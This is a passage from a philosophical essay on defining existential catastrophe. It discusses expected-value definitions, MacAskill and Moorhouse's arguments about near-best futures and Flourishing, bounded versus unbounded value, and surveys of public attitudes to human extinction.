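Even when expected values exist, an ex ante definition can give surprising results. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and that survival is worth 100 and extinction 0. Someone then invents a weapon that cuts the chance of survival to 40%. The expected value falls from 90 to 40, a loss of about 56%. At a 50% threshold, the invention is therefore an existential catastrophe, like the nuclear stand-off described earlier. This holds even if nobody ever uses the weapon, in which case the invention would not be a catastrophe ex post.

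Readers of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report disagreed similarly about the prehistoric eruption of the Toba volcano. One said the eruption had left about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans alive. Another doubted that it had destroyed most of the expected value, given how well things had gone since. A third replied that a high probability of extinction was a loss of expected value at the time, whatever happened later.

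Whether the weapon counts also depends on how surprising its invention was, even though the weapon is equally dangerous either way. If people thought it had a 10% chance of being invented, the expected value beforehand was 85, and the loss is about 53%. If they thought the chance was 30%, the expected value was 75, and the loss is about 47%, which is below the threshold.

These differences affect published estimates. With a 10% chance of the weapon, the chance of extinction is 15%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe is 19% because it includes cases in which someone invents the weapon and humanity survives. Preventing the invention would raise the expected value from 85 to 90 under either definition. The weapon therefore raises a question only about labels, as long as readers know which definition a forecaster used.

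Small losses, like the run of setbacks described earlier, are a more practical problem. If the future has an expected value of 100 and ten unexpected setbacks each remove 10% of what remains, humanity loses about 65% of that value, though no single setback passes the threshold. A funder who compares projects by how much expected value they add would have valued preventing the first setback at 10 points, but one who supports only projects to prevent existential catastrophes would have rejected projects to prevent any of the ten.

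If everyone had foreseen the ten setbacks, the expected value would have been 35 from the start and would not have fallen when each one happened. The setbacks would still be worth preventing, because stopping any one of them would raise the expected value from about 35 to 39. A funder can work that out without deciding whether any of them is a catastrophe.

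## Whether a good but far from ideal future counts as a catastrophe

In Flawed abundance, people live in a rich and peaceful world with 10% of the value of the best feasible future, and they may not notice that anything is missing. Some philosophers think this is roughly what we should expect if humanity survives. If they are right and such a future counts as an existential catastrophe, even people confident that humanity will survive should think an existential catastrophe is likely.

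### How a wonderful future could fall far short

MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue for low expectations about the future in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the *Better Futures* series of August 2025. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of value, so we have only one chance in 10,000 of doing better. They measure value by comparing gambles, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 100. They call a future "near-best" if it scores at least 90 and "mostly great" if it scores at least 50.

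Their main test case is Common-sense utopia, a future in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live on Earth or beyond it at any one time. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a guarantee of this future with a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their intuitions strongly favour the guarantee, which would make Common-sense utopia worth more than 10, but they conclude that this intuition is mistaken.

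A moral view is "easygoing" if a wide range of likely futures come close to the best by its standards, and "fussy" if very few do. Total utilitarianism is extremely fussy. We could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so even a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of what a totalist could hope for. Common-sense utopia, which fits inside one solar system, would achieve a far smaller fraction still.

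Views other than totalism can be fussy too. People with very different values already think the world falls far short of what it could be. Someone who opposes abortion can point to more than 70 million abortions a year, an environmentalist to the loss of species, and a socialist to extreme inequality. Wealth and technology won't necessarily settle such disputes, and they may create new ones. If future people own conscious digital beings as we now own software, those beings may live much worse lives than they could have had. If digital beings can vote, they may soon outnumber everyone else, and someone who thinks human values are especially important might then see almost everything worthwhile disappear. Many of these choices have no option that is safe on every reasonable moral view.

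### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill divides the value of the future into two factors. Surviving, *S*, is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing, *F*, is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. If the future is worth 0 after such a loss, its expected value is *S* × *F*.

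MacAskill's illustration sets *S* at 0.8 and *F* at 0.1, which he says is close to his own view. The expected value is then 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.1, a gain of 0.02, while making the future ideal whenever we survive would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72. The ratio of the two gains is

*S*(1 − *F*) / [(1 − *S*)*F*] = 0.72 / 0.02 = 36.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
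|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

These ratios compare two complete solutions, neither of which exists. On the figures in the top row, raising Flourishing by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising Surviving by one point, but it may be much more than eight times as hard. MacAskill thinks this is the strongest argument against his position, and he claims only that the two kinds of work are in the same range of priority.

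In *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, Dickens (2020) made an earlier comparison with an even more lopsided result. He calls a future "disappointing" if civilisation avoids extinction, collapse and dystopia but never realises its potential. In his example, extinction, survival on Earth alone and settlement of the galaxy are equally likely, and settlement is worth a trillion times as much as staying on Earth. He concludes that ruling out the Earth-bound future would be a trillion times better than ruling out extinction. This assumes, as he says in a note, that humanity would stay on Earth if it escaped extinction. If it instead had an even chance of settling the galaxy, as the original odds suggest, ruling out the Earth-bound future would be only about twice as good as ruling out extinction.

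MacAskill gives a reason to think the truth lies in between. A world that only just escapes extinction is more likely than others to be badly coordinated and poorly run, so we should expect its future to be worse than that of a world that was never in danger.

### What the loss is compared with

Whether Flawed abundance reduces expected value depends on humanity's prospects beforehand. The table compares four starting points from which humanity settles permanently at 10.

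| Prospects beforehand | Expected value beforehand | Change on settling at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Practically certain to reach 10 | 10 | None |
| One chance in ten of 100, otherwise extinction | 10 | None |
| Even chance of 100 or extinction | 50 | A loss of 80% |
| MacAskill's illustration | 8 | A gain of 25% |

The top two rows have the same expected value but describe very different situations. If humanity is practically certain to reach 10, it will probably never lose any expected value, so a forecaster using the expected-value definition should put the risk of existential catastrophe near zero. If humanity has a 10% chance of reaching 100 and otherwise dies out, the same forecaster should put the risk at 90%. Someone who compares outcomes with the best feasible future, and uses a 50% loss threshold, would instead say that humanity is almost certain to suffer a catastrophe in the first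 case.

The bottom two rows resemble a real disagreement. Dickens reports Ord's guess that humanity has about a one in two chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually achieving something close to the best future open to it. Dickens points out that this leaves out disappointing futures, so Ord must either think they are very unlikely or count them as existential catastrophes. Settling at 10 would be a terrible loss on Ord's figures, but slightly better than expected on MacAskill's, because humanity would at least have survived.

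The two could agree completely about life in Flawed abundance and still classify it differently, just as the optimist and the pessimist could with the tyranny. Anyone persuaded by *No Easy Eutopia* should therefore stop counting some mediocre futures as catastrophes. This fits well with MacAskill's own terms. He equates existential catastrophe with a failure of Surviving, so a future worth 10 counts as survival with poor Flourishing.

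### Value as a product of many factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as a product of factors to explain how so much value could disappear without an obvious disaster. Suppose there are ten factors, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and population, each scored from 0 to 1. A civilisation that scores 0.8 on all ten seems successful, but 0.8<sup>10</sup> is only about 0.11. A civilisation that scores 1 on nine factors and 0.1 on the tenth does about as badly.

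In their own version, the factors are independent, and each is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, while a future better than 99.9% of the others is worth about 0.48. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only about 0.034, or 7% as much as the one at 99.9%.

These results depend on multiplying the scores. Averaging the ten scores of 0.8 would give the future a value of 0.8. Multiplying makes sense for some factors, such as population and average wellbeing, whose product is the total that totalists value. It is less clear that a happy and free population of near-identical people would be worth almost nothing because it lacked diversity. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with one serious flaw to the life of someone who is doing well except for severe depression, which may be much closer to an average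 life than to an excellent one. Severe depression can spoil many of the other goods in a life, but many flaws don't have that effect.

The assumption of independence matters as much. If each of five factors has an even chance of being 0 or 1, the future has one chance in 32 of being ideal when the factors are independent, and one chance in two when they always succeed or fail together. A civilisation that reasons well might get most things right as a result, which would make an excellent future much more likely than it is in the simple model.

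Carl Shulman raised a related problem in a comment on the summary by MacAskill and Moorhouse. If value is so fragile that humanity will get many factors wrong, correcting one of them still leaves a very poor future. If value is the product of ten factors, each at 0.8, perfecting one raises it from 0.11 to 0.13. With a hundred factors, perfecting one raises it from about two ten-billionths to slightly more. Shulman concluded that much more is at stake in worlds where things would otherwise go right. MacAskill answered that the objection works if there are a hundred factors but perhaps not if there are five, and that people could also try to improve all the factors together.

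The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, because no factor can go below zero. If average wellbeing is negative, high scores on other factors, such as population size and duration, make the future worse. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says that the series omitted such futures to keep its argument focused, not because he thinks they are very unlikely or unimportant.

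The omission affects what "Flourishing" measures. An average of 10 could come from a future certain to be worth 10, or from a 75% chance of one worth 20 and a 25% chance of one worth −20. In the second case, raising the bad outcome to 0 would raise the average to 15 without improving the good one. Someone facing those odds might reasonably worry more about ending up below zero than about missing the ideal.

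### Whether value has an upper limit

The most natural way to be easygoing is to hold that value has an upper limit. Suppose a future with *w* units of wellbeing is worth 100 × (1 − e<sup>−*w*</sup>), and Common-sense utopia has two units. Common-sense utopia is then worth about 86, and no future, however vast, could be worth over 14 points more. This matches the feeling that nobody should gamble such a world on a small chance of something better. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, if we could have Common-sense utopia for certain, no future seems good enough to justify giving that up for a 0.1% chance of reaching it and a 99.9% chance of extinction.

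The problem arises with very bad futures. The same paper describes Common-sense Infernotopia, in which people have used all the resources of the solar system to support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. Suppose badness also has a limit, at −100, and that Infernotopia is worth −99, one ten times as large is worth −99.9, and a painless end is worth 0. Then it would be right to accept a 99% chance of multiplying the suffering by ten for a 1% chance of a painless end, because the gamble's expected value is 0.99 × −99.9, or about −98.9, which is slightly better than −99. Yet hardly anyone would accept this gamble. If ten times as much suffering is instead ten times as bad, it would be right to accept the gamble only if the chance of a painless end were above 90%.

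But if goodness has an upper limit and badness doesn't, survival can look worse than extinction. Humanity could perhaps reach 10<sup>22</sup> star systems. If a utopia around one star is already close to the upper limit, filling all those systems with suffering would be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one in 10<sup>22</sup> chance of that would outweigh everything good about survival. The extinction benchmark would turn negative, and the usual formula for an existential catastrophe would fail.

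Some bounded views are still fussy. Suppose we score good and bad things separately, and one star system's worth of either adds or removes more than 50 points. A civilisation spread across 10<sup>22</sup> systems would fall below 50, and so fail to be mostly great, if one system's worth of its resources went into suffering. We could instead subtract the suffering from the happiness before applying the limit, but then a future whose vast amounts of happiness and suffering cancel out would be no better than extinction, and adding one small utopia around one more star would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible, though they accept that this view is easygoing.

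We may be unsure which of these views is right. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, someone is equally confident in three views, on which Common-sense utopia is worth 80, 80 and 0.01. The average is about 53, just enough to count as mostly great. However, this calculation puts the best feasible future 100 points above extinction on every view. When astronomers in the 1920s began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, anyone using this method would have had to give an unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in everyday choices. That seems absurd, and the methods Moorhouse and MacAskill consider more plausible give unbounded views more influence over the assessment of how good the best futures are. They don't claim to know which method is right.

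### Whether the best uses of resources are far better than the rest

A view without an upper limit is even fussier if a few uses of resources produce far more value than the others. *Beyond Existential Risk* examines the claim that the best uses are, roughly, more than a thousand times as valuable per unit of resources as the average of the other worthwhile things people are likely to do. If this is true, Flawed abundance would be an unusually good result, because most futures that missed the best uses would be worth less than 0.1% of the best future.

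To judge the claim, we need to compare the best uses of matter with what people will probably do with it. Pointing out that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless is a bad argument for the claim, since almost every possible arrangement of metal fails to be a car, but General Motors still makes cars.

If value consists of pleasure, we have a little evidence about how much the best experiences exceed the rest. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and the novelist Fyodor Dostoevsky described seconds of bliss before his epileptic seizures as worth ten years of life. In a preliminary survey that the paper cites, over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many reported much higher ratios. These reports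 suggest that a few experiences are far more intense than the rest, though a ratio of two is much smaller than a ratio of a thousand.

Psychologists have found that sensations such as brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings do too. If so, multiplying the resources that produce a pleasure would add only a little to it. But this may hold only within one kind of experience. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but holding a baby is vastly better than eating ice cream.

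The gambles people would refuse count against the claim. Suppose you can choose between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years with no net wellbeing. If the best possible experience were more than a thousand times as good as those moments, the gamble would have the higher expected wellbeing. Most of us would probably still refuse it. That could be because we dislike risk, so the paper also compares the ten good years with a certain three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years with no net wellbeing. The ten good years still seem better, or at least not clearly worse.

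We may be unable to imagine how much better the best future would be than a good one. Evolution had little reason to make intense joy easy to feel. An animal can lose its whole genetic future in a few minutes but can't gain anything comparable in that time, which may be why terrible pain is easier to produce than rapture. Other kinds of minds might be capable of much more intense joy. The evidence is even thinner if value includes beauty or knowledge, and the paper recommends agnosticism. That seems right, so we should not rely on the possibility of much greater value to show that a good future would be nearly worthless beside the best one.

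### Whether later generations could reach the target

Even a narrow target may be easy to hit if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines whether later generations will aim at it. MacAskill had earlier put Flourishing below 1%. Some of the essay's arguments raised his estimate to close to 10%, and further work lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.

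The essay argues that everyone is unlikely to come to agree. People with different values now agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost anything. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who values only pleasure may want a world of undifferentiated bliss, in which someone who values achievement would see almost no value. More reflection might not help, because their views could move further apart, like two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions.

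Wealth also won't necessarily make people generous. The essay estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence about people who might be millions of times richer than we are, but it doesn't suggest that generosity grows quickly with wealth.

Compromise looks more promising. If one group wants Common-sense utopia and another wants as much happiness as possible, the first could have the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. This works because the first group is easily satisfied. Two groups that each want every galaxy for a different purpose have much less to offer each other, unless they can find a use that serves both, such as creating beings who are both blissful and wise. Forethought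 also warns that a group might threaten to create suffering to extort resources from people who care about it. Carrying out even a small share of such threats could destroy much of the future's value if suffering counts for more than happiness.

The probability of such a compromise affects which events count as existential catastrophes. Suppose the future will have a value of 90 if humanity's descendants compromise and 10 if they don't. If the chance of compromise is 30%, the expected value is 34, and an event that locks in the value of 10 beforehand removes 71% of it. That is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss. If the chance is only 5%, the expected value is 14 and the same event removes 29%, which is below the threshold. People who are optimistic that later generations will compromise therefore have more reason to fear an early lock-in, even one that leaves everybody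 comfortable.

### Whether "catastrophe" is the right word

In a comment on Dickens's essay, William Kiely imagined a future in which life fills the universe for billions of years and flourishes beyond anything we can picture, but which has less than 1% of the value of the best one. He wrote that it "feels wrong" to say an existential catastrophe had occurred before all this happened. Michael St Jules replied that someone with this feeling may have a reason to reject the kind of total utilitarianism on which we should maximise expected value. On that view, the gap between extinction and Kiely's future could be far smaller than the gap between his future and the best one. Another commenter was happy to call all disappointing futures existential catastrophes, since they involve losing our potential.

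St Jules is right that the stakes could be that large, but we can describe large stakes without calling them a catastrophe. Someone who inherits a million pounds when they could have inherited a billion has missed out on a lot of money but has not been ruined. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse himself warns that expressing value as a fraction of the best feasible future can make good futures sound barren. A world with one hundred-thousandth of the best possible value might still be far better than ours, and its joy and freedom would be real.

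Dickens prefers to keep the terms "disappointing future" and "existential catastrophe" separate. He grants that a disappointing future may technically be an existential catastrophe, but says that people who work on existential risk almost always use the latter term to mean extinction or some other global disaster. He adds that a disappointing future doesn't happen at any particular time.

Merging the terms would also change published estimates, as counting Plateau does. Dickens polled an online group for effective altruists, and 12 people responded. On average, they gave humanity a 19% chance of achieving its potential and a 39% chance of a disappointing future, which leaves 42% for existential catastrophes of the usual kind. Counting disappointing futures as catastrophes would raise the estimated risk of catastrophe to 81%. Twelve people from one group can't tell us how likely these futures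 are, and their answers to each question ranged from 0.1% or less to 90% or more.

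## What the public thinks about extinction and lost futures

Arguments about Plateau, the scenario of a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology, often appeal to what most people would think of it, and surveys can test those claims. Surveys can also show whether a definition of existential risk matches ordinary usage and picks out events that people widely fear. This matters if governments are to use the definition to set priorities. Surveys can't show which axiology is right, since most people could be wrong about ethics. Cremer and Kemp, who want the field to pay far more attention to public opinion, accept this limit.

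A linguist writing for Oxford University Press (2024) notes that people increasingly use "existential crisis" for a threat to humanity, as when President Joe Biden called climate change "a global, existential crisis". That could mean a threat of extinction, a threat of permanent ruin, or just a very serious problem. Pollsters don't always use the technical sense of "existential risk". For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked roughly 1,500 adults in Britain to name likely causes of human extinction, which is only one kind of existential catastrophe.

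This matters in law because judges often give a word its ordinary meaning if a statute doesn't define it. The Legal Priorities Project, a group of legal researchers, therefore included the ordinary meaning of "existential risk" among its research questions for 2022. The U.S. Code avoids the problem by defining the term as a risk of extinction.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. He predicted that most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the second would end human history.

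Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this prediction on about 2,500 people, drawn from the British and American public and from students at Oxford. They replaced the wars with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Schubert and colleagues describe people who chose the difference between the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

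Some participants saw one of four other versions. In the first, the victims were zebras, and in the second, people became sterile instead of dying. The third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the fourth, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The researchers also gave the basic version and the fourth to 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

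| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23.5% | 18.8% | 36.9% | 85.7% |
| Zebras | 44.3% | 34.6% | – | – |
| Sterility | 46.6% | 28.8% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50.3% | 39.5% | – | – |
| Very good future | 76.7% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 94.6% |

Parfit was right that most people don't consider human extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues think this is partly because people focus on the victims and forget about the long run. The British results fit this explanation well, since the share who considered extinction uniquely bad roughly doubled when people were sterilized instead of killed, or when the victims were animals. In the United States, the effect of sterilization was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

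The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in a different order, which was 17% of the British participants and 34% of the Oxford students in the basic version. In a separate study of 183 Americans, 22% said human extinction would not be bad, so Greaves's extinction benchmark may not work for a sizeable minority of people.

### What the answers imply for the definitions

The question about gaps is close to the comparison in Greaves's formula. If the absence of catastrophe is worth 100 and extinction 0, someone who thinks the gap between no deaths and 80% dying is greater than the gap between 80% dying and extinction must value the 80% catastrophe below 50. That catastrophe would then remove more than half the value that extinction would, so it is existential at a 50% loss threshold, unless a permanence condition excludes it. Among participants in the basic version who ranked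 no catastrophe first and extinction last, about three-quarters of the British and four-fifths of the Americans judged the first gap greater. An extinction-only definition would exclude the 80% catastrophe, and so would a definition by lost potential if humanity recovered.

Perhaps these participants cared mainly about people alive today. Suppose the lives of the present generation are worth 1, everything that comes later is worth *F*, and the survivors of a catastrophe are certain to recover fully. Then a future without a catastrophe is worth 1 + *F*, a future after the 80% catastrophe is worth 0.2 + *F*, and extinction is worth 0. The first two outcomes differ by 0.8 and the last two by 0.2 + *F*, so extinction is uniquely bad if *F* is above 0.6. Even someone who valued all of later history only as much as the present generation should find extinction uniquely bad.

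But the basic version didn't mention recovery, and participants may have doubted that the survivors would recover. Suppose *F* is 100, the survivors have a 40% chance of recovering, and the future is worth nothing if they fail. The 80% catastrophe then leaves an expected value of 40.2 out of 101, a loss of about 60%. A participant with these beliefs cares a great deal about the future, but still says that the gap between no deaths and 80% dying is greater than the gap between 80% and everyone dying. If the chance of recovery is 50% or less, no value of *F* makes extinction uniquely bad. The basic question therefore can't distinguish people who neglect the future from people who think that losing 80% of humanity would probably ruin it.

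This also complicates the most striking result, the jump when participants read about a very good future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the quality of the future matters to people. But in that version humanity was also certain to recover, whereas the reminder of the long term said only that recovery was possible. Only the version with the very good future mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some participants may have been responding to these differences.

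The 183 Americans provide better evidence that quality matters. Those who expected a better future tended to consider extinction worse, with a correlation of 0.51. On average, the group expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

These results fit a definition by expected value fairly well, because that definition also makes the badness of extinction depend on what we could otherwise have expected. The idea of lost potential also has some appeal, at least to people who have just read about a wonderful future. The results give less support to an extinction-only definition as a way to identify the worst events. But its defenders mostly want a term that scientists can apply consistently, and they could keep the definition even if nobody found extinction uniquely bad.

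More careful thought might bring the public closer to Parfit's view. In both countries, participants who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But the link was modest, and people can do well on such a test without having thought hard about ethics.

### How much priority people give to extinction

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024), which also appeared as *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction, but considered it only one of several important issues. Among Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, and the median chance they thought would make prevention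 the highest priority was about 30%. Giving people reasons to rank prevention higher had little effect, which suggests that argument may not change people's priorities much.

Someone who agreed with Bostrom about the stakes would not wait for the risk to reach 30%. The answer is surprising even from someone who cares only about people now alive. A 5% chance of losing 8 billion people means 400 million expected deaths, about sixteen times Ord's minimum estimate of 25 million for Covid. Participants may have thought that nobody could do much about the risk, or they may not have multiplied the probability by the number of deaths. Either way, we can infer little about their axiology from their priorities.

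The 5% figure may depend on how researchers ask the question. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports that Spencer Greenberg ran several online studies in 2017 in which the median estimate for the next 50 years ranged from 0.00001% to 1%. The shorter period might explain a factor of about two, but not a range that wide. Answers about priority also vary. The 183 Americans in the earlier study tended to rate work against extinction as more important to fund than other areas of government such as education and health care, a stronger view than Coleman and colleagues found.

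Martínez and Winter (2023) report in *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* that legal experts and laypeople also want the law to protect the long-term future much more than it does, whatever their gender, culture or politics. In an article for Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, they add that the gap between actual and desired protection was wider for people in the far future than for any other group in the survey, including animals and the environment.

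A wide gap may mean only that respondents think the law now gives future people almost nothing, not that they put future people above everyone else. It also doesn't show that they would regret it if those people were never born. Someone with a person-affecting view can want strong laws against leaving nuclear waste for later generations and still see no loss in there being fewer generations. These surveys are therefore good evidence that people care about the long run, but they don't show whether people would accept the totalist's reason for fearing extinction.

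### Whether the usual definitions are unrepresentative

Cremer and Kemp argue that the outlook behind the usual definitions is rare, and cite two surveys. In one, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Only some consequentialists are utilitarians, and only some utilitarians are total utilitarians. In the other, a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were male, and the median age was between 30 and 33.

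The survey of philosophers is only indirectly relevant, because consequentialism is a theory of right action, while the definitions require only a view about which outcomes are better. A philosopher who thinks we must never kill an innocent person to prevent a catastrophe can still believe that an outcome with more total wellbeing is better. Still, the figure shows that researchers can't treat total utilitarianism as the agreed view of experts.

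The transhumanist survey is weaker evidence because it covers only people who had joined a particular organisation. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many others would accept some or all of transhumanism. Their claim that few people combine transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism is better supported, since a combination can't be more common than its rarest part. But people can use Ord's definition or the expected-value definition without accepting any of the three.

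The comparison between the public and people committed to reducing existential risk supports Cremer and Kemp better than either of their surveys. Of the people who compared the gaps in the basic version, 86% of the committed group found extinction uniquely bad, against 19% of the American public. Only 28 members of the committed group answered the question, but the difference is very large. In the version with a very good future, it narrowed to 95% against 67%. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about what would happen to the survivors, or how good their future would be, rather than how much a good future is worth.

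The very good future was a world of happier people without war or crime, not an especially transhumanist one. The text didn't mention space settlement, digital minds or an enormous population, so we can't infer that the same people would mourn the loss of Bostrom's 10<sup>58</sup> simulated lives. When Schubert and colleagues asked the 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. That is some way from totalism, though not a clear rejection of it.

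Many people may value the continuation of humanity for its own sake. In a conference poster, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report that people prefer a longer human history with fewer people alive at once, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter one with more people at once. This preference is closer to Frick's view that humanity itself is worth preserving than to totalism, which judges outcomes by their total wellbeing. It also suggests that a permanent fall in population would alarm most people less than it would alarm a totalist, as long as humanity lasted.

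None of these studies asked about Plateau or Dictatorship, so Cremer and Kemp's claim that Bostrom's verdict on Plateau is unintuitive remains a guess. Participants' preference for a long history could support or weaken that claim, because Plateau lasts a billion years but a civilisation that kept inventing might last far longer. Participants also came from only a few countries, and people elsewhere might see a future without new technology differently.

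A researcher could test the verdict by asking people to choose between Plateau, with its billion years of decent life, and the gamble implicit in Greaves's formula. At a 90% threshold, the gamble is a 90% chance of painless extinction now and a 10% chance that history continues as it otherwise would. Few people seem likely to choose the gamble.
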